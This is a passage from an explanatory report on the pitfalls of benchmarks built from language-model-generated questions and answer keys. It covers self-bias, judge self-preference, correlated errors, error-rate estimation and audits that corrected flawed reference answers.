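Language models repeat questions when generating test cases. The published CitizenQuery-UK prompt includes an instruction to make questions independent of one another, but no list of the questions generated from the same page in earlier runs. The usual remedy is to convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, use software to flag pairs whose numbers are very close, and delete one question from each pair.

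For tax questions, a check for duplicates should compare the deciding facts and the answer as well as the wording. Two versions of the Brisbane question that differ only in the date of residency look like duplicates, but the answers are 20% and 40%. The team should keep both, because together they show whether a model uses the date. Conversely, two questions with hardly a word in common may depend on the same sentence of the same page.

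Deliberate variants are useful, but they add less information than their number suggests. If a model doesn't know a rule, it will probably fail every rewording of the question. Statisticians estimate the effective number of separate questions as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is how strongly the results for those versions go together, from 0 to 1. If the team's 600 rewordings are three versions each of 200 questions and ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 600 ÷ 2.6 = 231 separate questions. KrishokChat's 28,993 general knowledge questions come from 4,048 pairings of a passage with a purpose, or about seven versions each, so a small difference between two models on that part of the test means less than it seems to.

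Reza and colleagues assigned each original to the training or test portion before making variants, so for most of the benchmark a model could not train on one version and be tested on another. The invented team should likewise keep all versions of a thread together if it publishes some items and holds back the rest.

### Checking that generated questions resemble real ones

Majithia and colleagues included four forum-style samples in the CitizenQuery-UK prompt because generated questions tend to be stiff and full of keywords, while real ones are wordier and vaguer. The samples run from about 170 to 240 characters, but the questions Qwen wrote average 120. Qwen seems to have copied the samples' first person and everyday subjects, but not much of their rambling. The samples probably helped, though the shorter length suggests that they didn't solve the problem.

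Vagueness matters more than length because a model may need to ask for a missing fact before it answers. In the invented grid, 44% of real threads leave out a decisive fact. If only 5% of the generated questions do, the test will reward models that answer at once and will hardly ever check whether they ask for what is missing. Prompts often exclude vague questions by accident. The CitizenQuery-UK prompt allows only questions about definite information, which makes the answers easier to write but excludes many of the situations in which people need advice.

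Users' errors are the hardest part of their questions for a language model to imitate. A model will add spelling mistakes if asked, but the important errors are mistaken beliefs, such as thinking that a visa settles someone's tax residency. Reza and colleagues concede that their generated questions can't reproduce the spelling, mixing of languages or back-and-forth of real conversations with farmers. One remedy is to give the model a real thread with the personal details removed and ask for a question with different facts but the same misunderstanding.

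The team can then run a blind test by mixing 100 real questions with 100 generated ones and asking tax advisers to say which are which. Guessing would get about half right, and a score above about 57% would be unlikely to come from guessing alone. If the advisers score much higher than that, the team should find out how they recognized the generated questions and change the prompt.

Reviewers comparing generated questions with real ones should not be asked which are better. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of how models handle consultations with simulated patients, clinicians gave simulated dialogues higher average quality ratings than dialogues adapted from real conversations. People may well prefer a tidy question to a real one, so a high rating can be a sign that a generated question lacks features of real ones.

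Even generated questions that pass for real can produce misleading scores and lead to the wrong choice of model. Reza and colleagues trained a small model on their generated questions and compared it with five others. On new general knowledge questions from the same generator, it had the highest word overlap with the reference answers, scoring 0.31 against 0.17 for the next model. On 350 of the real farmers' questions, it scored 0.12 and came third, behind Gemini at 0.22 and Gemma at 0.14. The real questions also covered different topics, so style may explain only part of the drop.

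## How generated cases can favour the model that wrote them

The small model that Reza and colleagues trained had practised on questions from the generator that wrote its test. A generator that takes its own test may have an advantage without any such training. It can gain in four ways:

| Source of the advantage | How the generator gains | Example from the invented tax test |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | It writes about subjects it knows well and leaves out others | It writes many questions on work deductions and none on owners who became residents partway through |
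| Style | It words questions in a way that it can interpret easily | It sets out the facts in the order it would use itself |
| Reference answers | It makes the same mistake in the answer key and in the test | It gives a former foreign resident the full 50% discount both times |
| Grading | It scores its own replies more generously than other graders would | It marks down a shorter reply that is equally correct |

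The last advantage arises only if the generator also grades the test, but the other three can raise its score even if tax advisers grade every reply.

### A false gap of six points

Suppose 200 of the invented team's 2,000 generated reference answers are wrong. The team uses the set to compare model A, which generated it, with model B, from another company. Both models actually answer 83% of the questions correctly.

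| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and matches a correct reference answer | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Right, but the reference answer is wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, but repeats a wrong reference answer | 140 | 20 |
| Wrong, and doesn't match the reference answer | 200 | 320 |
| True accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Score on the generated set | 87% | 81% |

Model A gets credit for 140 wrong answers and loses credit for 60 right ones, so its score is four percentage points too high. Model B gets credit for only 20 wrong answers and also loses credit for 60 right ones, so its score is two percentage points too low. If A had repeated only 20 of the key's wrong answers, both models would have scored 81% and the comparison would have been fair. How much the key distorts the comparison depends on both how many errors it contains and which models repeat them.

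Both models score 83% on the certified set, which exposes the false gap. But the team has only 400 certified items, so it has to allow for chance. The gap is six points on the generated set and zero on the certified set, and the standard error of the difference between those gaps is

√[(0.87 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 2,000 + (2 × 0.83 × 0.17) / 400] ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before anyone takes it seriously, so a six-point bias is only just detectable. The team would miss a bias of this size nearly half the time. Generating more cases would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 certified items. Adding the 200 expert items would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

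This calculation treats the two models' results as independent. In practice, they tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them question by question is more precise. If one model were right and the other wrong on only 10% of the certified items, the standard error of the certified gap would fall from 2.7 points to 1.6.

Even a clear difference between the sets wouldn't prove self-bias, because the certified questions are not a random sample and model A might really be better at the other questions. Contamination could also hide a real bias by raising A's score on the certified set.

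### Measuring self-bias against a human-made test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias by comparing a model's results on its own test and on a human-made one. Tests differ in difficulty, so they first divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human-made test

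If models A and B are the reference group, A's relative score is 87 ÷ 84 = 1.036 on the generated set and 83 ÷ 83 = 1 on the certified set. A's self-bias is the difference, 0.036.

The researchers used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate tests of mathematics and language understanding. They compared the results with those from two widely used human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a self-bias of 0.103, a model that would match a group average of 70% on a fair test would score about 77% on a test it generated.

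A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had seen the human-made mathematics test in training, and that four had seen the human-made language test. Those models tended to do relatively badly on generated tests because their scores on the human-made ones were too high. This distorts the figures for individual models but should cancel out of the averages, because the same seven models served as the reference group and so their relative scores on any one test must average exactly 1.

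To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time. For style, they had each model reword the human-made questions and kept the human answers. For wrong reference answers, they kept the human questions and used the model's own answers as the answer key. For topics, they kept the model's questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them, because using people would have been too much work.

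| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| From topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong reference answers account for about 67% of the summed effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough because the three effects add up to more than the overall bias, so they must overlap. The topic figures are also weaker because o3-mini and two of the seven generators came from OpenAI, and any mistakes they shared would look like an advantage in topics. The main finding doesn't depend on o3-mini, since the researchers measured the effect of wrong answers against human answers.

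Topic choice may matter more in tax than in these experiments, because a generator asked for tax questions can leave out a whole subject, such as residency, while one asked for algebra problems has little room to do so.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models score higher, on average, against keys they wrote themselves than against keys from the whole group. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A says "yes" 80% of the time while model B says it 40% of the time. Two separate attempts by A match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and two by B match 52% of the time, for an average of 60%. An attempt by A matches one by B only 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. The calculation never uses the right answer, so a model can gain points on its own key just by being consistent.

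### When one model both writes and grades

Many projects also use the generator as the automatic grader. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested this with machine translation, mainly from languages with little written material for models to learn from, such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. The researchers then ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated

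bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative bias means that a model does better on its own test. When each model both wrote the test and graded the translations, it ranked itself first. For example, Claude gave its own translations an average rank of 1.12. The other two models both put Claude last, at 1.56 and 1.78, which average 1.67, so Claude's bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

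These are the averages for translation into English:

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models were more biased when they wrote and graded than when they only wrote. Xu and colleagues conclude that the effects of writing and grading compound. That may be true for Claude, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 were most biased when they only graded. The grading-only texts came from a human-made collection, so those results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

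In the same experiment, the texts became easier to translate when the models had to write a translation along with each one. The error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A tax generator that has to answer its own questions may similarly produce questions that are easier for it to answer, so it seems safer to collect the questions first and the answers separately.

Asking the models only for texts didn't remove the bias, and odd style seems to be part of the reason. About 22% of Gemini's texts in the low-resource languages contained heavy repetition. In an Aymara passage about mobile phones, it wrote the same word dozens of times in a row, then translated the passage into a tidy English paragraph. Writing-only bias was lower with the 50 most varied texts out of each 200 than with the 50 most repetitive. When the models also graded, the difference was smaller, and for GPT-4.1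 it was not significant.

Other models' rankings are a weak standard for judging self-bias. With only three models, each model's bias figure depends on rankings from the other two. If both underrated Claude, its self-bias would look larger than it is. Human rankings of the same translations would help settle this.

The results may also overstate the problem for an English tax test. Bias was much smaller when the models wrote the texts in English. On open-ended chatbot questions in English, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, though GPT-4.1's figure was −0.205, about the same as in Bemba. But fluent English only reduces oddities of style, and a model that writes it perfectly can still get the capital gains rule wrong.

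The three models ranked three weaker open models in largely the same order. Self-bias is therefore most likely to change a decision when the generator is compared with models of similar quality.

### Whether graders really prefer their own answers

The evidence closest to expert advice comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from American clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. This gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

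The comparison uses the same answer each time, so a model can't seem biased just because it writes good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other graders also placed them about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 was close to the largest it could have had.

Removing the grading criteria hardly helped, leaving the average bias at 1.26 places in a sample of 100 questions. Hiding who wrote each answer also gives little protection, since showing graders the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether each model or its rivals judged that model's answers more accurately.

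Other researchers have found much less self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warned that a model's high marks for its own work may be deserved, and proposed comparing them with independent judgements. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison isn't enough, because graders sometimes guess. If a mathematics problem is too hard for a model, and it has to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it may pick its own half the time by chance.

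Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the grader chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On one general knowledge test, however, Llama 3.3 70B still chose its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models'. On news summaries, GPT-4 instead favoured other models' inferior work.

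*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result with ten graders. They seemed to favour their own work at first, but the effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two graders that gave nearly the same high scores to good and bad work. An analysis that included all ten graders and allowed for differences between them also found no significant self-preference.

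Random ranking could explain part of what Ansari and colleagues found for the two Qwen models. These models' answers usually ranked near the bottom, so a Qwen grader that ranked partly at random would move them up towards the middle. But random ranking would move Claude Opus 5's answers down and make little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were already near the middle. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably do favour their own answers, or the kind of answer they write.

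The type of question may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The control removed more of the apparent bias on mathematics and coding than on truthfulness or following instructions. A tax question with a definite answer, graded against a correct reference answer, leaves less room for preference than an open-ended medical question.

### Models that learned from the generator

Generated cases can favour a tested model even if it and the generator come from different companies. Developers often train small models on answers from larger ones, and the small model picks up some of the larger one's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two copies' replies, and each tended to favour the copy trained on its answers.

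The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from the two teachers. A score of 23.6% means that if a copy wins 50% of comparisons on average, its win rate is about 62% from its own teacher and about 38% from the other.

| Relationship between the training data's generator and the grader | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
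| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the teacher 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions. It was close to zero in the comparison of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, so the problem doesn't affect every pair of models.

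The experiment measured grading, but a student model could also learn factual mistakes from its teacher. If a company trained its tax assistant on answers from model A, the assistant might repeat A's errors about residency and earn points for them when A also wrote the reference answers. Companies rarely say whose answers they used in training, so the team testing the assistant may not know that the two models are related.

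### Why different models make the same mistake

The usual remedies rely on other models to catch the generator's errors, so they work poorly if those models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another test of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

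Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Another experiment used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models scored too high because they matched some of that model's mistakes, and models from the same company as that model sometimes gained the most. Stronger models scored too low because they lost points whenever they were right and the key was wrong. An answer key from an old or weak model can therefore penalise the best model in a test.

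In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same answer from nine wrong options. When so many models choose the same answer and it differs from the official key, the key may be wrong, so some of these apparent shared errors may be correct answers.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists shared bias, memorised shortcuts and a preference for options in certain positions as possible causes of agreement between models. Training on the same texts is another likely cause. Many summaries of Australian tax law probably describe a 50% discount for owners who hold an asset for a year, without mentioning foreign residents. Models from five companies could all learn the same incomplete rule from these summaries.

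The problem also occurs in work that needs expert judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school pupils were struggling in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another much more (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human reference answers (0.52 to 0.60). Without the human answers, the high agreement would have looked like evidence of accuracy.

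Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both models. If the correlation is 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%.

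In their experiments, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce shared error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping it at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce shared error to 6.3%. An accurate checker can therefore be more useful than one from a different family. The measured effect of using different families was also small. Shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. The experiments used simple true-or-false claims, and the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their written replies.

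### Remedies and their limits

Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies separately and together. The starting figures differ slightly from those above because these runs used a larger group of reference models.

| Method | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 |
| Generators share their lists of topics | 0.118 | 0.075 |
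| Generators reword one another's questions | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| Generators reconsider answers after seeing others' | 0.111 | 0.058 |
| All three changes | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| All three, with the tests pooled | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| The same, with a weight for each generator | 0.014 | 0.001 |

**Several generators.** Pooling tests from several generators made by far the largest difference, mainly because it dilutes each model's advantage. Suppose the invented team splits its 2,000 cases equally between model A and three other generators, and each generator repeats its own errors as often as A did. A would score 87% on its own quarter and 81% on the rest, or 82.5% overall. Its false lead over model B would shrink from 6 points to 1.5. But all four generators would still have this lead over B, which wrote none of the cases.

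The weighting method gives more weight to generators whose results agree with the pooled results. This makes sense if each generator has its own bias, but if most of them share a mistake, the method may give less weight to the one that avoided it.

Cross-paraphrasing, in which a second model rewords the questions, reduces the generator's advantage in style, but style was the smallest of the three effects. The second model also adds its own style and may change a fact that determines the tax. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, removing stylistic habits from replies cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In another test, which used human judgements, paraphrasing didn't reduce the bias at all.

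In **calibration with other models**, the generator sees the other models' answers and reasoning, then decides whether to change its own reference answer. This reduced self-bias in all three subjects that Yuan and colleagues tested. But in mathematics the share of correct reference answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, again with o3-mini as the judge. In a set of 2,000 cases, that would mean about 216 wrong answers instead of 246.

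Adding more models to a panel has diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula that discounts rewordings of the same question, their nine votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The panel agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong.

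People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so models may do better on a tax question with a clear rule. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found large differences between subjects. In one mathematics test, every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, which no voting method could fix. In a sample of 130 questions from a science test, there was no question that every model got wrong. The team can't assume that tax resembles either subject. Giving each model the text of the law would probably help more than adding a tenth model.

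The simplest precaution is to leave the model that generated the cases, and others in its family, out of the ranking. Majithia and colleagues, for example, could have left out the Qwen models when they reported results on CitizenQuery-UK. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but the excluded model may be the one the team most wants to assess.

Other models may still share A's errors after A is removed from the comparison. Suppose model C, from another company, learned from A's answers and repeats 100 of the 200 wrong reference answers. If C is otherwise as accurate as B, it will score 85% to B's 81%. Using a generator that nobody plans to test avoids excluding a candidate, but that generator still needs to be accurate, or the strongest tested models will lose points for correct answers.

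With all their remedies combined, Yuan and colleagues raised the correlation between models' scores on generated and human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions. This large improvement took about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The generated tests separated strong models from weak ones more reliably, but the higher correlation doesn't show that the reference answers were right. A team that wants to know how often a model gives correct tax advice needs correct reference answers.

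Experts can keep the generator's mistakes out of the answer key if they write their own answers before seeing the generator's. The invented team can't afford 2,000 such answers. If experts corrected all 200 wrong reference answers, models A and B would both score 83% on the generated set, but any gaps in the topics it covers would remain.

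## Checking the generated answers and correcting them over time

The invented team can at least have its experts check some of the 2,000 generated answers. If they check a random sample, the team can estimate how many answers are wrong. If they check answers that conflict with other models' outputs, they will find more errors per hour, but the team won't learn the overall error rate. Both checks are worth doing, starting with the random sample.

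### Estimating the error rate

Suppose experts check 300 of the 2,000 answers, chosen at random, and find 30 errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, or 200 wrong answers in the whole set. The standard error is

√[p(1 − p) / n] = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 7% to 14%, so the set probably contains between 140 and 280 wrong answers. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many checks.

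The formula breaks down if the experts find no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The team can instead work out how high the error rate could be before a sample with no errors became unlikely. If 3% of the answers were wrong, a random 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even if CitizenQuery-UK's 100-pair review had found no errors, the full set could still have contained hundreds of wrong answers. In general, when a random sample of n answers contains no errors, the error rate could still be about 3 ÷ n.

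Because the invented team labelled each case with the method that produced it, it can also see where the errors are:

| Method | Cases | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a certified question | 600 | 90 | 3 | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| Change a fact | 600 | 90 | 3 | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| Write from an official text | 800 | 120 | 24 | 20% | 14% to 28% |

The overall rate is 10%, but it varies widely between types of case. On these figures, the team should spend its remaining expert hours on the cases written from official texts, and leave those cases out of the test if it doesn't have the resources to fix them.

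The experts will also miss some errors, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did when they accepted claims with planted mistakes. To estimate how many they miss, the team can hide deliberately wrong answers among the 300. If the experts catch only three-quarters of these, the sample probably contains about 40 errors rather than the 30 they found, which raises the estimated error rate to 13%.

### Finding the wrong answers

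To find errors faster, the team has two models from other companies answer every generated question using the official source, without showing them the reference answer. It flags an item when both models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer. Suppose this flags 150 of the 1,700 unchecked items, and experts find that 90 of those 150 reference answers are wrong.

| | Random sample | Flagged items |
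|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 300 | 150 |
| Errors found | 30 | 90 |
| Errors per 100 checks | 10 | 60 |

Checking flagged items finds six times as many errors per check, but the result doesn't give an error rate for the whole set. The 60% covers only items that looked suspicious, and dividing the 90 errors by all 1,700 items gives 5%, which assumes that every unflagged answer is right.

The two models also answered the 300 questions in the random sample, so the team can estimate how many errors they miss by counting how many of the 30 known errors they would have flagged. If they would have flagged 16, they catch about half. The 1,700 items should contain about 170 errors, so about 80 remain after the experts have corrected the 90. Those 80 are probably mistakes that the checking models share with the generator, such as forgetting the residency rule. Shared mistakes are also the most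 likely to inflate a tested model's score.

After 450 checks, the estimated error rate across the set has fallen from 10% to 4%. The checks would take about 40 hours at 5.4 minutes per question, the time physicians spent revising criteria for Lyu and colleagues. They will take longer if the experts work out their own answers first, as they should.

### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

Ye and colleagues ran a targeted search of this kind on MedCalc-Bench, the medical benchmark in which they judged at least 27% of the test answers to be wrong or impossible to compute. Each item gives a model a patient's case notes and asks for one of 55 standard medical scores. To create the answers, GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, such as age and blood results, and scripts calculated the scores. The benchmark's makers also reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand.

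Some errors came from GPT-4 misreading the notes. It seems to have mistaken a patient's haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, a physiologically impossible albumin level, and the script then calculated an answer of −2.75. Some scripts were also faulty, including one that double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Other questions had no sensible answer. One required a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such questions and changing the reference answer to "not available", to test whether a model will decline to calculate.

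The audit had three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, examined each label and the steps behind it. Five copies of the model worked separately, and the researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four objected. They counted 279 labels, or 26.6%.
2. The same model calculated each score again from only the notes and the question. Five copies agreed closely enough to give new labels for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model judged another 66 impossible to calculate. Together they make up 27.3% of the 1,047.
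3. Three physicians worked out answers to 50 items chosen for strong disagreement between the old and new labels, in most cases without seeing either. The old labels matched the physicians' answers on 10 items (20%) and the new labels on 37 (74%).

The 20% and 74% figures apply only to contested items, so the benchmark as a whole is much more than 20% accurate. If the physicians would have rejected 80% of all 286 disputed labels, about 229 would be wrong, which is still 22% of the test. The true figure could be higher, because some of the other 761 labels may also be wrong.

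Ye and colleagues also estimate the average size of the errors across the whole test. In that estimate, they treat the old and new labels as agreeing to within 5% on all 761 items, but 160 of them never got a new label because the five copies disagreed too much. Those 160 are probably among the hardest items in the benchmark.

The physicians rejected 13 of the 50 new labels, so replacing the whole key with Gemini's answers would have removed many errors but added some. Only one physician reviewed each item, so some of their judgments may also be wrong. Some items may not have a single right answer, because when notes cover several weeks, it's often unclear whether the question is about the patient's condition on admission, at its worst or at discharge.

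The similar totals from the first two phases, 26.6% and 27.3%, offer only limited reassurance because both phases used the same model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way. The two totals could also cover different items.

Even so, the errors in the old labels were large enough to affect models' scores. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, and the same replies scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones. Some of that increase may come from mistakes that the tested models share with Gemini, since physicians had checked only 50 of the 887 revised labels.

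Wrong labels also do damage when developers train on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, both scored 28% on the 50 physician-labelled items. Afterwards, the copy trained on the new labels scored 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. These 50 items are again the contested ones, where the choice of labels matters most. The difference was 8.7 points on the 887 items, where Gemini's labels were also the answer key, and about one point on other medical tests.

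Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the scripts themselves and found more than 20 faults. In one script, someone had misspelled "liver disease", so no patient with liver disease got points for it. Experts who checked only a random sample of items might find two or three errors that seem unrelated. Experts who find a wrong answer should therefore trace its cause and check every item that depends on the same rule or code.

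### When a tested model corrects the key

Answers from the models under test sometimes reveal errors that the experts missed. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), one reference value, taken from a published paper, was wrong. Twelve models gave the right value but scored 49.82% on that item, while two that matched the published error scored 100%.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also had to correct some of the reference answers for 50 unpublished physics problems. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the physicists who had contributed those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution matched Astra's answer, and Astra finished with 49 of the 50 right.

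This is good evidence that the corrections were sound, because the experts reworked the solutions and most of the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. But Chandra and colleagues describe this kind of review only for cases where Astra's answer differed from the key. If they checked less closely when another model's answer differed, that model could have lost points for a right answer.

The answer key was widened after the final runs because two questions didn't specify which convention to use. It now accepts the conventions that the tested models used. This was fair to those models, but a future model might still lose the point for using another reasonable convention.

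Correcting the answer key only where one model's answers differ from it can make a comparison worse. In the earlier example, models A and B both answer 83% of the generated cases correctly. The key generated by A contains 200 errors, of which 140 raise A's score and 60 lower it.

Suppose the team rechecks only the answers that count against A. It corrects the 60 errors that lower A's score but leaves the 140 that raise it. A's score rises from 87% to 90%, further from its true value. B's score rises from 81% to at most 84%, so A's false lead is still at least six points.

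Rechecking the answers that count against B would find 180 of the 200 errors, because B repeats only 20 of them. Both scores would then be within about a point of 83%. The team should therefore review every item that at least one tested model gets "wrong". Models unlikely to share the generator's errors are the most useful for this review.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts recheck six physics benchmarks. On four of them, the experts checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, to save time. On HLE-Physics, one of the four, they removed 86 of 202 questions as flawed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had got all 86 wrong, removing them alone would have raised its score to 82%.

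On another benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, the experts checked all 50 questions and repaired most of the flawed ones. The gains, in percentage points, went to different models:

| | Questions checked | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Those GPT-5.6 Sol had failed | 31 | 29 | 24 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All | 26 | 32 | 28 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most on the benchmark where its own failures determined which questions experts checked, and the least on the one where experts checked every question. One-sided correction would produce this pattern, but comparing two benchmarks with different questions can't prove that it did. Because the removed questions were flawed and all three models improved a lot on both benchmarks, the finding that the benchmarks had understated the models' abilities seems sound, but the differences between models are less reliable.

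Krohn-Grimberghe's estimate of how well a model could do on MedCalc-Bench has the same weakness, because nobody checked whether any answers counted as correct matched errors in the key. GPT-5.2 still failed 58 items. Krohn-Grimberghe blamed the key or the scoring for 19 of them and called another 10 ambiguous. The more optimistic estimate, 97.4%, gives the model credit for all 29.

### What evidence a correction needs

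Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, set a good standard in their audit of nine benchmarks built on written rules. For each fault, they record the faulty part and version of the benchmark, a case or source passage that demonstrates the fault, a control comparison and the effect on scoring. They propose a new answer only if it follows from the information the tested model had.

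In the tax benchmark RuleArena Tax, taxpayers had to subtract one line of the form from another and enter zero if the result was zero or less. The program that calculated the reference answers left out that last step, an error anyone can verify from the form. For one taxpayer, it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero and calculated a refund of $387, but under the form's instructions the taxpayer owed $703.

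Xiao and Cai fixed the program and ran it again for all 300 cases, which changed 27 reference answers. They then rescored three models' saved replies and reported losses as well as gains:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

The fix didn't depend on which model had flagged the problem, so it is hard to call it one-sided. It still reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to 4. Haiku lost one point, for a reply in which several errors had cancelled out and happened to match the old key.

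Evidence sometimes reveals an error without showing the right answer. In OpenExempt, a bankruptcy benchmark, one reference answer gave $4,450 as the most a debtor could protect of an $8,200 car under a particular exemption, but a later answer protected the full $8,200 under the same exemption. The two answers can't both be right, but Xiao and Cai didn't certify either amount as legally correct. They also rejected a proposed correction to another benchmark as a false alarm. Their readings of the rules relied partly on language models and involved no specialists in the fields, so a tax team should require more thorough checking.

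The invented team could require the following before it changes a reference answer:

- the passage of law or official guidance that applied on the item's date
- a worked calculation, if the answer is a number
- agreement from an expert who worked out the answer before seeing the key or the model's objection
- a list of other items that depend on the same rule

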